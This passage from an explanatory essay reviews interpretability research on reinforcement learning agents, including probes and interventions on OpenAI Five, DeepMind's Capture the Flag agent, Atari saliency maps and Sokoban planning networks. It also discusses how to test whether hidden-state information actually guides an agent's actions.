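Researchers could also keep the position fixed and vary the agent's hidden states. Suppose the heroes stand halfway between two towers in two recorded games, heading for the top tower in the first and the middle tower in the second. The researchers could start many games from that same position, half with the hidden states from the first game and half with those from the second. If the heroes usually continued towards the tower that matched their hidden states, those states would contain information that affects where the heroes go.

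The most direct test would be to alter the hidden state until the decoder predicts an attack on the middle tower instead of the top one, then count how often the heroes change course. The results would need to be compared with those from random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might make the agent abandon an attack. Raiman and colleagues do not report such a test, so their results show that the hidden state contains information about future attacks, but not whether the agent acts on it.

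A decoder can also look more accurate than it is because the agent's own games cover too few situations. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested probes on agents in small tasks with a hidden state. In ten tasks, the probe results had looked better than they should have because the agents visited some states much more often than others. In another task, the probe's score for recovering the state fell from 0.48 to 0.26 when the test no longer relied on the agent's own choices. OpenAI Five's two games against OG were against a different opponent, but they are too few to measure a decoder's accuracy.

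### What the Capture the Flag agent's network contains

Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used simpler probes on their Capture the Flag agent. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag, and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. For each of the resulting 200 questions, they trained a linear probe on the agent's internal state, using 4.5 million game situations.

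Jaderberg and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it gives a higher value to a random moment when the fact is true than to one when it is false, so guessing scores 50%. The probe for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91% with the final agent and 70% with an agent trained by plain self-play. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested an untrained copy of the network, one of the controls missing from the OpenAI Five study.

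These probes measure knowledge of the current situation more than planning. Twenty frames is at most 1.3 seconds, and a running player's position one second from now depends mostly on their current position. The agent's internal state held information about the past particularly well, which is useful in a game where players see only what is in front of them.

Single neurons encoded some facts. One, for example, was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 training games, this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 it was concentrated in one.

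To find such neurons, Jaderberg and colleagues looked for the single neuron and threshold that best separated moments when a fact was true from moments when it was false. They counted a neuron as selective if this rule was right more than 97% of the time over 100 games. How impressive that accuracy is depends on how common the fact is. It would be impressive for a fact that is true half the time, but if a teammate holds the flag only 3% of the time, a rule that always predicts "no" is already right 97% of the time.

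Even a neuron that is active only when a teammate carries the flag might have no effect on the agent's actions. Researchers could test this by holding the neuron at its usual inactive value while a teammate has the flag. If the agent then stopped protecting the teammate but otherwise played normally, the neuron would be part of how it decides to protect the flag carrier.

The agent's memory provides somewhat better evidence that it used stored information. Besides its recurrent network, the agent had a separate memory for storing and looking up information. Once it had found the entrances to both bases on a new map, it mostly looked up memories formed at those entrances. Jaderberg and colleagues compared these choices with random lookups from places the agent had visited. The preference shows which memories entered the network's later calculations, but not what the agent did with them.

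### Saliency maps and the stories people tell from them

One way to make a saliency map is to blur a small region of the screen, run the network again and measure how much its scores for the possible actions change. Repeating this across the screen gives a map in which the most influential regions look brightest. Another way is to calculate how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output.

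Jaderberg and colleagues used this second method on a neuron that responded when an opponent held the flag. In one example, the neuron was at first most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. After the agent tagged that opponent and the flag returned to base, the neuron was most sensitive to the information displayed on the screen. The map shows only which pixels could change the neuron's activity, so it does not establish that the agent was watching the carrier and then checking the score display.

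Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers had used such maps to explain agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of those came with a further experiment to test the explanation.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and the saliency map lights up around it, which suggests that the agent is aiming at the tunnel. If so, moving the tunnel should move the bright area with it. When they shifted or mirrored the bricks, the brightness around the tunnel varied with the tunnel's position, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it.

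The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was almost always bright on the saliency map, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. The changes reduced the agent's earnings by different amounts, but the score's brightness stayed nearly the same, so brightness was a poor measure of how much the score affected the agent. In the last test, enemies seemed to brighten when they came close to the player, but the researchers found no meaningful relation between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies barely changed their brightness.

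These experiments show that a saliency map can suggest a plausible explanation that further tests do not support. However, the Breakout test does not rule out that the agent aimed at tunnels, because it measured changes in the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball. The agents also had no memory and played simple games in which researchers could move every object. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeatedly changing the game would work less well with recurrent agents, which can remember earlier changes.

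One problem with blurring or masking part of a picture is that the result can be one that never occurs in the game, and a network may respond to it in ways that have little to do with its normal play. The same problem would arise with OpenAI Five if someone erased one hero's health from its input and left the other values unchanged. Moving a hero in the game and letting the game calculate the new observations would avoid this.

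### Changing the plan inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have run much stronger tests in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents in these studies use a recurrent network that runs three times before each move. Like OpenAI Five, they were trained with reinforcement learning, without a built-in search function or a program that predicts the results of moves.

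In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call a model-free agent a planner only if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates their consequences, and uses that evaluation to help choose its actions.

The first linear probes predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if at all. Similar probes predict the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. The probes did far better with the agent's internal state than with the puzzle's visible layout, even though the layout contains everything needed to solve the puzzle. The OpenAI Five study lacks this comparison with observations. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters each, so they could hardly have worked out a solution by themselves.

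When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and the agent sometimes replaced an impossible route with a longer one that worked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave its network extra time to compute.

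Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan by editing its internal state. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could take either a short route or a long one, and 200 in which a box could. The agent normally chose the short route. A linear probe has a list of weights for each direction and one for "never". They added the "never" weights to the internal state at squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one, so that the agent would choose the long route and still solve the puzzle. They compared the results with those of random changes of similar size.

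| Change to the agent's internal state | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random change | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random change | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The percentages are the share of puzzles that the agent solved by the long route. Random changes succeeded about a third of the time in some tests, so without this comparison a success rate of 56% would look like much better evidence than it is.

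Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar changes in harder, standard puzzles. They measured how well each probe predicted a fact and how often changing the network's representation of that fact changed the agent's next action accordingly. For the best-case figure, they tried every other direction or choice and counted a success if any worked.

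| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect on the action | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86% | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of the agent | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Which box comes next | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Which target comes next | 54% | 5% | 13% |

In the second and third rows, a probe could predict the next box fairly well, but changing that prediction inside the network seldom changed what the agent did. Similarly, a decoder for OpenAI Five might predict the next tower just as accurately, yet changing that prediction inside the network might have just as little effect on what the heroes do.

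However, a small effect doesn't prove that the agent ignores the information. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the internal state at only one square, while other squares still contained the old plan. The agent also often returned to a better plan once they stopped interfering. And the probe may have picked out the wrong part of the network.

The last explanation proved at least partly right. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network directly and found that it stores its plans in particular *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. A high number for a square in a "push right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right when it reaches that square.

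Changing the channels for the agent's own movement redirected the agent 53% of the time, compared with 21% using the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that tend to be active alongside these. Those channels help a probe make predictions, but changing them does not change the plan.

They also tested whether the agent needs these channels by erasing their stored values at each step, so that the network had to recalculate them from the latest observation and could not carry a plan forward. Erasing the 59 channels that store paths lowered the share of puzzles solved by 58%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 11%. To control for the number of channels, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered the share by 41%.

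Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network builds a plan. Its connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other, and removing the connections responsible left both paths active. Strengthening the connections that extend paths enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 board. The researchers found the same main features in four other agents they trained separately.

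In 2024, the group tentatively concluded that the agent does not search by comparing several plans, because their probes had found no sign of this. The later study found competing paths and a mechanism that chooses between them. It also found that the agent prefers short routes because they connect sooner, and that it does not separately calculate each route's length. A probe can only find what it was trained to look for, so its failure to find an ability is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

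### What a small, fully visible puzzle leaves out

In Sokoban, the future position of every box depends only on the agent's own moves, so a probe that correctly predicts where a box will go also provides information about what the agent will do. In Dota 2, whether a tower falls also depends on five opponents, many of whom may be out of sight, so a change in the probe's prediction can come from a change in what they do.

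The Sokoban network is also much easier to examine. It has about 1.3 million parameters, less than 1% as many as OpenAI Five, and it keeps separate numbers for each square of the board, so researchers know where to look for plans about that square. OpenAI Five's LSTM has no such layout.

When information is hidden, the best plan may also depend on what the agent later sees. A Sokoban agent can settle on one sequence of pushes, but a Dota 2 team may do better with a conditional plan, such as attacking a tower unless three defenders appear. A decoder that gives one number for each tower can't distinguish a firm conditional plan from an uncertain forecast. Researchers could test for such a plan by restarting the game from the same moment with different numbers of hidden defenders and checking whether the agent reliably calls off the attack at a certain number.

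An agent in such a game might also need to represent what it cannot see, in principle as a full belief state. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) points out that agents can act almost as well as an ideal player under partial observation even when their internal representations are not equivalent to the ideal belief state. Strong play therefore does not prove that a network contains a full belief state that could be read out.

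*SkyNet* (2026) looked for hidden information directly, using linear probes on card-game agents to predict the total value of cards that the agent could not see. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on an ordinary agent did not score above 0. Probes on one version that was also trained to make predictions about the game scored 0.08 for the agent's own face-down cards and 0.17 for the opponent's.

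These traces are weak and appeared only after training that encouraged them. The ordinary agent might have stored this information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. It may also have had little to store, because a player often has no good evidence about a face-down card. Comparing the probe's guesses with the best possible guesses from everything the agent had seen would show how much information the agent failed to keep.

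A network can also encode information about the hidden state without using it to choose its next move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trained probes on language models to find what it calls internal beliefs about opponents' strategies, private cards and hidden roles, and it describes a gap between these beliefs and the models' actions. The models had not learned their games the way AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did, so the result does not show that those agents have the same gap. But it is a reason to test separately, in any agent, whether the information a probe finds affects the agent's actions.

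Researchers could use the example of the StarCraft II scout that dies after finding a factory for flying units to test whether an agent acts on beliefs about things it can't see. They could compare two games in which the agent's current observations are identical, but the scout saw the factory in only one. If a probe can distinguish the games from the agent's hidden state, that state contains information about the factory. The researchers could then take the game in which the scout never saw the factory, change the hidden state to match the other game's, and check whether the agent starts preparing for aircraft. If it did so more often than after random changes, that would be evidence that a belief about the factory guides its play.

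In a team game, researchers would also have to decide whose hidden state to change, since each of OpenAI Five's heroes has its own. Changing one hero's plan might send only that hero to the wrong tower, while changing all five might redirect the whole team. Comparing the results would help show whether the heroes follow a shared plan or mainly respond to one another's movements.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for more work on interpreting networks that have already been trained, since redesigning a large system to make it easier to understand may make it play worse. Among other methods, they suggest altering internal states to change how agents coordinate, but they note that such studies remain rare for groups of agents. They also warn that explanations can be illusions and that the field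 has no agreed way to check them, because nobody knows an agent's true reasons. Researchers could test decoders and interventions on a small team trained to follow a known plan, such as always attacking the tower with the fewest defenders, and check whether they recover that plan before using them on an agent like OpenAI Five.
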